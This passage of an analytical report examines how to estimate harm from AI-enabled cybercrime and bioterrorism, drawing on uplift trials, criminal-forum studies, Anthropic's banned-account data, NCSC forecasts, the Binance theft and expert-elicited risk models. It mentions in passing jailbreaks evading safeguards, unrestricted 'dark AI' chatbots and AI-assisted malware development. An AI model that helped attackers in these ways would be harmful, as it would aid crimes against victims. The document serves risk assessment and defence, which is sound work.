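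### How quickly results expire

Most of the models tested in trials published in 2026 are far behind those available in December. The newest models in RAND's hacking trial date from August 2025, and agents available by April 2026 could solve all the trial's challenges. Mythos Preview was even more capable, and Anthropic restricted access to it at first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then developed its Fable models to make abilities at that level more widely available, with safeguards.

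As a rough guide to the pace, AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a figure that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also reports. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026. The estimate is for models working alone, so it doesn't mean that uplift has grown tenfold, but growth that fast makes a reassuring result from 2025 a poor guide to current models.

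Reassuring trial results go out of date faster than worrying ones. If novices gained little from a 2025 model, they may still gain a lot from its successor, so an old trial that found no effect can't justify removing precautions. An old trial that found a large effect can still justify them, because novices will probably gain at least as much from a better model unless its developer has added stronger safeguards.

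The most durable result of an old trial is often its measure of how well people do without AI, because that changes more slowly than the models do. According to METR's article, novices' ability in the laboratory was a major point of disagreement before the Active Site trial. In that trial, five of the 76 people in the control group succeeded at the core tasks, which leaves a range of roughly 3% to 14% for the underlying success rate. But more than half of the control group succeeded at growing cells, which researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Even these baselines will become outdated as people learn from AI in everyday life and bring that knowledge into a control group.

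Researchers can also reuse the tasks from old trials to test new models, as RAND did. If they save money by giving the tasks to a new group of people with a newer model and comparing them with the old control group, any difference could come from who signed up, what they already knew about AI, or what was on the internet that year, because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

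## Reading evidence from real attacks and criminal markets

Trials measure how much AI helps volunteers. The company with the hacking model also wants to know how much AI has already helped criminals, who have had ChatGPT since November 2022. Several sources provide evidence about this, but none has a control group, and each covers only part of an attack.

| Source | What it can show | What it usually misses |
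|---|---|---|
| Criminal forums | What members ask for, sell and complain about | Private groups, people with a reason to keep quiet, and whether an attack worked |
| Accounts banned by AI companies | What users asked a model to do | Users who escaped detection, other companies' models, and what happened to the victims |
| Incident investigations | How attackers got in and what they took | What attackers did on their own computers |
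| Intelligence assessments | Judgements that draw on secret information about states and skilled groups | Evidence that outsiders can check |
| Surveys by security vendors | What many organisations have noticed or fear | Whether AI was involved, which victims can rarely tell |

It is hard to connect a particular model to a particular crime because investigators who can examine a victim's computers seldom see the attacker's requests to the model. The AI company can read those requests but seldom sees the victim.

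### Whether ordinary cybercriminals get much out of AI

According to the largest study of criminal forums, most members have struggled to make good use of AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language instructions). This produced 808,526 discussion threads up to 10 December 2025.
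2. They kept the 97,895 threads that began in or after November 2022.
3. They used software to group these threads by topic and track the topics over time.
4. They closely read 3,203 threads. They had drawn 600 of these at random, half of them spread across topics, and a language model had flagged the other 2,603 as being about coding or hacking with AI.

The close reading therefore covered about 3% of the selected threads, although one researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random draws were essential because the threads that the model flagged were mostly about coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues say that these alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, since other uses were far more common. Likewise, searching only for AI-written malware will turn up many examples but reveal little about how common it is.

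Forum members often discussed "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, but mostly they speculated or asked for free access. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one chatbot admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". People who could already program said ordinary chatbots saved them time, mainly on generic code. Beginners got more out of the ready-made scripts that have long circulated on the forums. AI was most useful in schemes that were already automated and earned little per victim, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

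Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026. From January, many forum members began coding with Claude, as programmers elsewhere did, but they still used it mostly for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. This is an important check on RAND's finding that a coding agent could solve hacking challenges that had defeated novices. If novices had lacked only a good agent, the forums would probably have contained more reports of success by July. Safeguards may partly explain the lack of success, because members had complained since late 2024 that jailbreaks usually stopped working within days.

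The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups. People with a profitable technique also have a reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would normally have started selling such a technique, and they found almost no market of this kind. This is a good argument about techniques that would work for many buyers, but it is much weaker for a skilled group that can earn more by keeping its methods secret.

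The amount of talk about AI is also a poor measure of its use. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may mean that the methods worked and people stopped needing advice. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that posts about AI were common in discussions of building up the means to commit fraud but got no more attention than other posts, probably because AI had become routine. AI hardly came up in discussions of carrying out a fraud and extracting the money, with 8 mentions out of more than 1,000. AI may be little use at those stages, or fraudsters may say less about them.

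### Banned accounts and the missing denominator

Anthropic's own data look more worrying. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. As on Dread, people used AI mostly to prepare for attacks.

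Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their uses of it are getting riskier.

The rising share can't show that there are more attackers. Anthropic selected these 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned because they had enough detail to match to the catalogue, which probably favours people who did a lot before the company caught them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many accounts it banned in total, and nobody knows how many malicious users it missed. Without these totals as a denominator, an analyst can't turn a count of known cases into a rate.

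Better detection could produce the same rise in the share, so the rise doesn't prove that attackers became more dangerous either. Suppose Claude has 2,000 low-risk malicious users and 1,000 higher-risk ones in both halves of the year. If Anthropic catches 10% of each group in the first half, a third of the accounts it catches are higher-risk. If it catches 25% of the higher-risk users in the second half, and still 10% of the others, the share rises to 56% even though the users haven't changed.

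Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also point to a shift in what people asked for. Requests to develop tools became 12% less common, while requests to list the accounts on a target system became 8.9% more common and requests to automate data theft became 6.2% more common. An attacker who makes either of the last two requests is usually already inside a network. This shift is better evidence of a real change than the scores are, although new detectors aimed at such activity could produce the same pattern.

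The scores aren't estimates of harm either. Each is a sum of points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but an analyst can't treat the scores as probabilities of success, and they aren't measured against what the same person could have done without Claude. Guru and colleagues say that the people who got the most uplift weren't necessarily more skilled. Their data show that people with modest skills asked for dangerous things, but not that those people succeeded.

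### A forecast to 2028 and an argument from history

In autumn 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so it may know about groups that never post on open forums.

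Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the agency's main forecasts from November. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. It considers it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier.

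The NCSC takes these phrases from a British government scale that matches each one to a range of probabilities. "Highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. People can therefore check the agency's calibration later.

However, the number is the probability that something happens, and doesn't measure how much harm AI adds. One ransomware attack on a hospital could make the infrastructure forecast correct, even if the same gang would have attacked it with ordinary malware. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is closer to what a risk estimate needs, but the summary doesn't say how large the increase will be. In December the agency went further and described "a major step change" in AI's offensive capability,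 in a blog post of that title. That claim is about capability, so it doesn't show how much harm will follow.

In August, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a more sceptical paper, *Beyond the Hype*. It argues that cybercriminals change their methods when they stop making money, and seldom just because a new technology appears. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s using technical elements that had been around for nearly a decade. Gangs had changed the business by specialising and by targeting organisations that could pay larger ransoms than individuals, and cryptocurrency gave them a convenient way to get paid.

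RUSI also argues that gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p gang used one software flaw to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, it showed signs of trouble managing them all. A model that finds more flaws would do little to help a gang in that position.

The history is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from AI. If the bottleneck is dealing with victims, a model that negotiates ransoms or sorts stolen files could be more useful to a gang than one that hacks. Gangs with a profitable method may have no reason to change it, but newcomers don't have a method yet, and states that want to spy or cause disruption don't need a profit. RUSI's commentary links to the forum study to support its claim that most cybercriminals aren't innovative, so a reader shouldn't count the two as separate confirmations.

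### How far the findings conflict

Most of these claims can be true together because they concern different people and periods. The forum study describes what people on open forums said up to July 2026. Anthropic's data end in March and cover people it caught whose activity was substantial enough to analyse. RUSI writes about gangs that want money, while the NCSC forecasts the next two years and worries a great deal about states. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC's head attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. Hackers working for those states have little reason to ask for advice on an open forum.

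It is also possible for 832 people to misuse Claude seriously while most of the many thousands on forums achieve nothing with it. Both studies would then be accurate, and the risk would depend mainly on how much damage the small group could do.

Hughes and colleagues think AI mostly helps people who already have skills, whereas Guru and colleagues think skill matters less and less. The forum study has somewhat better evidence because it includes people's accounts of failing, while Anthropic scored what people attempted. But those accounts come from people who chose to post, and self-reports about productivity are unreliable. Neither study measured whether attacks succeeded.

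### The Binance theft and the question of cause

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, summarises the company's account of what happened:

- **June:** An engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the development team.
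- **September:** A fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download an interview assignment that contained malicious code.
- **20 October:** The hackers used that engineer's computer to take control of two others.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to get into Binance's wallet systems and move the money out.

Observers disagreed about how large a role AI played in the theft. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that experts who spoke to Bloomberg thought the hackers may have used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Despite the article's headline, nobody had confirmed this, and the experts were inferring it from how complex and precise recent attacks had become. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal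 said the one new element was an internal Binance AI tool, which the hackers used to reach the two other computers. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model".

The experts' inference is weak because a state-backed group with months to prepare could be this precise without AI. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years. The size of the theft doesn't support the inference either, because it depends heavily on how much money the compromised systems controlled. But Segal's point doesn't show that AI made no difference, since a model can write fifty convincing job advertisements in an afternoon, even if a person could write each one without it.

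Chat logs from an AI company or a seized computer could prove that the hackers used AI, but it would be much harder to tell whether the theft would have happened without it. Suppose the group had a 10% chance of robbing Binance this year without AI and a 12% chance with it. AI would then account for a sixth of the risk, or about $1 billion of the loss. If AI had doubled the chance from 10% to 20%, its share would be half, or about $3.2 billion. We couldn't tell from one theft which figure is right. A tally of "AI-enabled" losses would include the full $6.3 billion in either case, even if AI had made no difference.

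Failed attacks on Binance could be more informative than successful ones. The company says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts during 2026. If it had counted the same kinds of attempt in the same way since 2021, analysts could see whether the number rose as AI improved and whether a larger share succeeded. They would still need to account for better detection and North Korea's growing interest in cryptocurrency.

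The theft is poor evidence about whether the company should release its hacking model. AI's clearest role was as a weak point in the victim's defences, and withholding a hacking model wouldn't fix that. Ben Collier, one of the forum researchers, similarly warned in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* that the immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems.

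### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Hughes and colleagues complain that security vendors have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that vendors and AI companies generally keep the underlying data private. But vendors also investigate many real break-ins, so ignoring them would mean losing a lot of good evidence. It is usually better to accept what a vendor observed and check its interpretation. For example, in its commentary on JADEPUFFER, a reported case of ransomware run by an AI agent, RUSI doesn't dispute that the attack happened but points out that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack.

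Vendors' surveys need more caution. If a vendor asks a thousand security managers whether they have faced an AI-enabled attack, the answers mostly measure what the managers believe, because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would be more useful to ask about things the managers can observe, such as how many break-ins they had and how the attackers got in, especially if the vendor used the same wording every year.

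AI companies have incentives both to exaggerate misuse and to play it down. Reports of serious misuse can make a model look powerful and support rules that burden competitors, but they also embarrass the company and can lead to tighter regulation of it. Reassuring reports make it easier to release the next model. Anthropic's analysis promotes the company's own safeguards, but Anthropic also acknowledges that better detection may have inflated its most striking number, which is a good reason to take the rest of the analysis seriously.

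The other sources aren't neutral either. Binance looks less careless if its attackers were sophisticated. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, and a report of a fake job interview could help sell it. The NCSC wants organisations to spend more on security. Universities benefit from publicity, and Edinburgh's headline that AI "fails to make inroads" is stronger than the paper, which found real use of AI in fraud and bot farming.

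### What large uplift would look like

If AI were helping criminals a great deal, the effects should eventually appear in data that don't depend on knowing who used AI.

**More attackers** would appear in investigations as more separate groups, and more people with no criminal past, than earlier trends would predict. British data show no such surge. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. The year before, the figures were 429 and 204, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. The NCSC may have changed which cases it takes or how it grades them, and incidents aren't the same as attackers. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with a large rise in serious attacks on Britain before September 2026. North Korean groups accounted for about 76% of cryptocurrency hacking losses in the first four months of 2026, so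 most of the stolen money went to experienced thieves.

**A shorter time from flaw to attack.** The useful measure is the number of days between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that uses it, compared across similar flaws over several years. An effect of AI could well appear early in this measure, because the Firefox test of GLM-5.3 showed that models can turn published fixes into working attacks. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reports the NCSC's warning that AI could let attackers exploit flaws before organisations install the repairs. Both the test and the warning concern what attackers could do, not how fast real attacks have become. Even a clear fall in the number of days would need to be compared with the trend before capable AI, because attackers may have been getting faster anyway.

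**New kinds of victim.** If AI made attacks easier, criminals would start to attack people who used to be too much trouble, such as very small businesses or speakers of less common languages. Hughes and colleagues found no discussion of new targets on the forums beyond speculation about news stories. The attack methods in the NCSC's figures also look familiar, since 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. Binance was an ordinary target for North Korean hackers, but its internal AI tool was a new way to move between computers. Investigators should be able to count attacks that use a victim's own AI tool fairly reliably, because the victim holds the logs.

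## Turning evidence into expected harm with risk models and expert judgement

The company with the hacking model now has test scores, trial results and reports of real attacks, but no figure for harm. To get one, it needs a risk model, which combines estimates of factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Nobody has measured most of these factors, so the result depends heavily on specialists' judgement.

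### Nine models of cybercrime

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published one of the first detailed attempts to do this for cybercrime. They chose nine combinations of attacker, target and attack type to model. The attackers range from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable state hackers).

| Attacker level | Attack | Target | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
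|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and impersonation | Organisations with money or valuable data | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | The same | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | The same | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading websites with traffic | The same | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Lower |
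| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Governments, defence and communications | Lower |

Murray and colleagues included only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so their finding that risk rose in seven of the nine can't show that AI makes most cybercrime worse.

The baseline without AI used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each risk model. Data on failed attacks were especially hard to find, because attackers mostly reveal their successes and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

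They then divided each attack into up to 14 stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the model multiplies together the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before. This treats each stage as either a success or a failure, but in a real attack, the attacker might succeed at one stage in a way that alerts defenders and makes later stages harder.

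To account for AI, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and asked, for example, how many ransomware gangs there would be if AI could solve a certain task and all the easier ones. Unlike human trials, this method can produce estimates for AI that doesn't exist yet. But the largest estimated rise was for phishing, which depends on persuasion, and neither benchmark tests persuasion. The phishing estimate therefore rests almost entirely on judgement. One reason to doubt it is that reported phishing did not rise notably in 2023, after chatbots could write fluent emails.

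### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to supply estimates, and nine took part. The nine considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, but still had to answer 50 questions each, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and answered every question again. Researchers call this kind of structured procedure expert elicitation.

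The specialists differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no natural limit. The difference is still a problem for the company, because its best evidence, from human trials, is about the chance of success, on which experts disagree less.

One specialist seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for a factor regardless of how capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they take the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one specialist to 0.8 for another. With only nine people, a few careless or overconfident answers can change the result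 considerably.

The other eight scenarios needed thousands more estimates, and Murray and colleagues got them from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the small-company ransomware scenario, these simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After the risk model multiplied the estimates together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

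Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But five roles played by one AI model aren't five independent opinions, so their agreement means little. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn that using AI systems to judge the risk from AI systems is circular. This case was unusually circular because Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score helped to define "current AI".

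### From ranges to a result

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by repeated random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, with values near the best guess more likely.
3. Multiply the values to get a figure for yearly harm.
4. Repeat this many times and look at the spread of the results.

Drawing every value from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, so the results include the case where the pessimist is right about everything. The spread shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year, so the top of the range isn't a forecast for an unusually bad year.

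Murray and colleagues defined "current AI" as a system that could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. They also estimated the risk from an AI that could solve every task in both, and it was much higher. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given. If the method works, the published figures for "current AI" are therefore probably too low for late 2026.

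The rises came mainly from AI adding attackers in some scenarios, and from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that specialists could find an estimate they disagree with and propose a better one, which is hard to do when an assessment gives only a rating of "high". They also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their risk methods. Letting specialists challenge individual estimates is a good reason to publish the small-company ransomware model. Nine people gave reasons for their figures, and a critic who expects fewer new gangs can change that figure and see how much the total moves. It is a weaker reason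 to publish the other eight models, where a critic would be disputing estimates generated by Sonnet 4.5. People might also quote a dollar figure without the warning that came with it.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose the company uses the four-factor formula and gets $90 million a year, as in the hypothetical example at the start. Its specialists think that each factor is right to within a factor of 3, meaning that the true value is probably between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the four errors are related:

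| Errors in the four factors | Uncertainty in the total | Range around $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A factor of 3² = 9 | $10 million to $810 million |
| All in the same direction | A factor of 3⁴ = 81 | $1.1 million to $7.3 billion |

The calculation is easiest with logarithms, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. When four independent errors of the same size are added, some of them cancel, and the typical total is √4 = 2 times a single error. If each error is a factor of 3, doubling its logarithm gives a combined error of 3² = 9. If the errors all go the same way, the total is four times a single error, which gives 3⁴ = 81.

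The truth is usually somewhere between the two. If AI agents turn out to be better at real break-ins than the tests suggested, more people will probably try, and more of them will succeed. Jackson and colleagues say in the workshop paper that most current models assume the factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related.

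One good study doesn't narrow the range much. If the company ran a perfect trial and learned the exact chance of success, the other three factors would still leave the total uncertain by a factor of about 6.7, down from 9. A study helps much more when it measures a factor that is far more uncertain than the rest. If the number of attackers is known only to within a factor of 10 and the other three factors to within a factor of 1.5, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers, and the company should study that first.

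Comparisons can be more reliable than totals because some errors change both totals by the same proportion. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-factor model to estimate that epidemics started by lone attackers would cause an expected 2,000 deaths a year without certain kinds of AI help and 14,000 with them. The 90% ranges are wide, at 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. The top of each is more than 200 times the bottom, and the two overlap a great deal. But two of the most uncertain factors, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of people it would then kill, are the same in both cases. If Righetti overestimated either of them threefold, both totals are three times too high, but the second is still seven times the first.

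The company can use this if it only needs to know which of two safeguards prevents more harm. This doesn't help much if the company has set a limit in dollars or deaths, because then the size of the total matters.

### Rare disasters and the average

Damage per attack is particularly hard to estimate because it has a heavy tail. Most attacks do modest damage, but a few do so much that they account for most of the average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $100,000 each and the other one costs $1 billion. The average is then about $1.1 million, and more than 90% of it comes from that one attack. If there are 100 attacks a year, there is a 61% chance that five years will pass without a $1 billion attack. An analyst who had only the records from five such years would estimate the average at $100,000, about one-eleventh of its true value.

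Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. Murray and colleagues asked for the most likely value of each quantity, because people find that easier to judge than an average. They then fitted a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an attack costs at least $100,000, most likely $500,000 and at most $10 million, the average is about $2 million, four times the most likely value. If the maximum is $100 million instead, the average rises to $17 million. The average therefore depends mostly on the maximum, the figure experts have the least experience with.

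This also helps to explain why the estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and some of the fall came from this change in shape rather than from any effect of AI. In the example above, lowering the maximum from $10 million to $5 million cuts the average from $2 million to $1.2 million, even though the most likely value stays the same.

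The human experts' results also had a heavy tail. The average exceeded at least three-quarters of the sampled values, so a few very high values pulled it up. The curve above assigns zero probability to losses beyond its maximum, and Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately in future.

### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

The company will keep learning about its model, so it needs a way to revise the estimate without starting again. A Bayesian network provides one. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks for judging when cyber risk has become intolerable. In a case study of phishing, they consider how AI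 makes messages more realistic, helps criminals choose and research victims, automates their infrastructure and increases the number of attacks, and also how it helps defenders. They aim to turn these concerns into measurable variables.

A made-up network with three variables shows how the method works. Suppose the company wants to know the chance that phishing losses will double next year. It thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals have an AI agent that can reliably research victims and write to them, and a 50% chance that email providers will introduce much better filters.

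| Criminals have a reliable agent | Better filters | Chance that losses double |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives a 16% chance that losses double. The company then tests an agent that criminals can easily get, and the agent passes. The company believes that a reliable agent would pass this test 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that criminals have a reliable agent rises from 30% to:

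(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

The chance that losses double rises to 23%. If the company then learns that the better filters are definitely coming, the chance falls to 13%, which is lower than before the test. A decision based on a capability threshold would have used only the test result.

A network can also combine opinions with data. Jackson and colleagues propose treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations. If an expert thinks that 20% of attacks succeed, the company might count this as 2 successes in 10 attacks. If it later observes 9 successes in 90 real attacks, the combined estimate is 11 in 100, or 11%. The opinion has less influence on the estimate as data accumulate, but someone still has to decide how many observations it is worth.

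The tables get large quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024 rows, and most of them will have neither data nor a considered expert view to support them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Murray and colleagues' nine models are also Bayesian networks, but they differ mostly in purpose. They follow particular attacks from beginning to end, while the Berkeley team behind the phishing study wants to track the wider conditions that could push risk past a limit. Both kinds of model have to get most of their probabilities from experts. Few outcomes are available to check either kind against, so the workshop paper suggests comparing several models with different structures. If they all rank the same safeguard first, that ranking deserves more trust than any model's estimate of total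 risk, though models that rely on the same experts could all make the same mistake.

### How well experts have predicted

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

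Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute, which ran the survey, thinks AI had probably passed a second milestone by then too. The participants therefore badly underestimated how fast AI was improving on tests.

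If the experts' answers were consistent, their estimate of the risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. Later that year, the institute asked a panel of 77 people almost the same question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels and exact wording differed, but it suggests that people's answers to "what if" questions, which Murray and colleagues' method depends on, may be a poor guide to what they will think when the event happens.

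The second test was the Active Site laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what the same panel of 77 predicted before seeing the results. The panel had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
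|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the experts expected too much. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

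The panel clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Whether it also overestimated uplift depends on how uplift is measured. The panel's medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial makes very unlikely. They also imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the range Hong and colleagues give for that ratio. The virologists expected a ratio of 1.3, the lowest of the three in the table. A risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift ratio would have been wrong mainly because of the baseline.

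The results changed the panel's view of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second, after people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of this agreement may reflect better information, but people also move towards a group's view when the group is wrong.

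Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate outbreak risk if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median estimate was 0.7%, about twice the original. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the success rate, because the forecast covered accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones, and laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

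The experts expected high test scores too late and practical success too soon, so the company can't correct its specialists by moving all their estimates in one direction. The two errors could cancel in a risk model and produce a total that is about right by luck. Having specialists write down their predictions before every trial, as they did here, would help. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR, found those predictions a very useful reference point. Two cases are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but a company that runs several tests a year could soon have a decent record.

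### Attackers who change their plans

A risk model treats an attack as a chance event, like a flood, but criminals look at the defences before choosing a target and a method. Analysts of terrorism have long argued about whether probabilities make sense for such opponents, and Righetti cites a 2008 review by the US National Research Council as part of that debate. Critics object that a probability based on past attacks can become wrong as soon as somebody acts on it.

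Suppose that criminals attack a company 90 times a year by phishing, with a 20% chance of success each time, and 10 times through software flaws, with a 15% chance. They succeed 19.5 times a year on average. The company then adds a safeguard that cuts the success rate of phishing to 5%. A model that assumes criminals won't change their methods predicts 6 successes a year, a fall of 69%. If all the phishers switch to software flaws, the average is 15, a fall of 23%. In that case the model overstates the safeguard's benefit by a factor of three, even though the safeguard works as intended against phishing.

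Modellers can include the attackers' choices by simulating many attackers and defenders who react to one another, or by adding time steps to a Bayesian network. According to the workshop paper, this is feasible but adds many more factors to estimate, and data on how criminals choose between methods are scarce. An easier precaution is to assume that attackers will always take the best route left to them. In the example this gives 15 successes, and the company doesn't have to predict how many phishers will switch.

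Others accept that models go out of date and plan to replace them often. Murray and colleagues expect to have to update and retire theirs as criminals change their methods, but participants in the workshop doubted that the field has enough resources to keep models current. According to Righetti, many terrorism analysts prefer a compromise that combines simple models, a wide range of experts, and a written discussion of the threat alongside the numbers.

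The objection is weaker for common cybercrime than for terrorism, because there are a great many attacks each year and historical rates already include the ordinary switching between methods. If RUSI is right that criminals mostly change methods when their current ones stop making money, those rates should stay reasonably accurate while the same crimes remain profitable. They are least reliable when something changes which crimes are profitable, as a powerful new hacking model or a strong new safeguard could.

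Defenders adapt too, but Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assumed that attackers can use all of a model's abilities without interference from safeguards. Both choices raise their estimates, while leaving out many kinds of attack lowers the total. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the company can't safely treat the result as a minimum or a maximum for the total risk, though some workshop participants thought that models like these give a minimum.

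## How much evidence a decision needs

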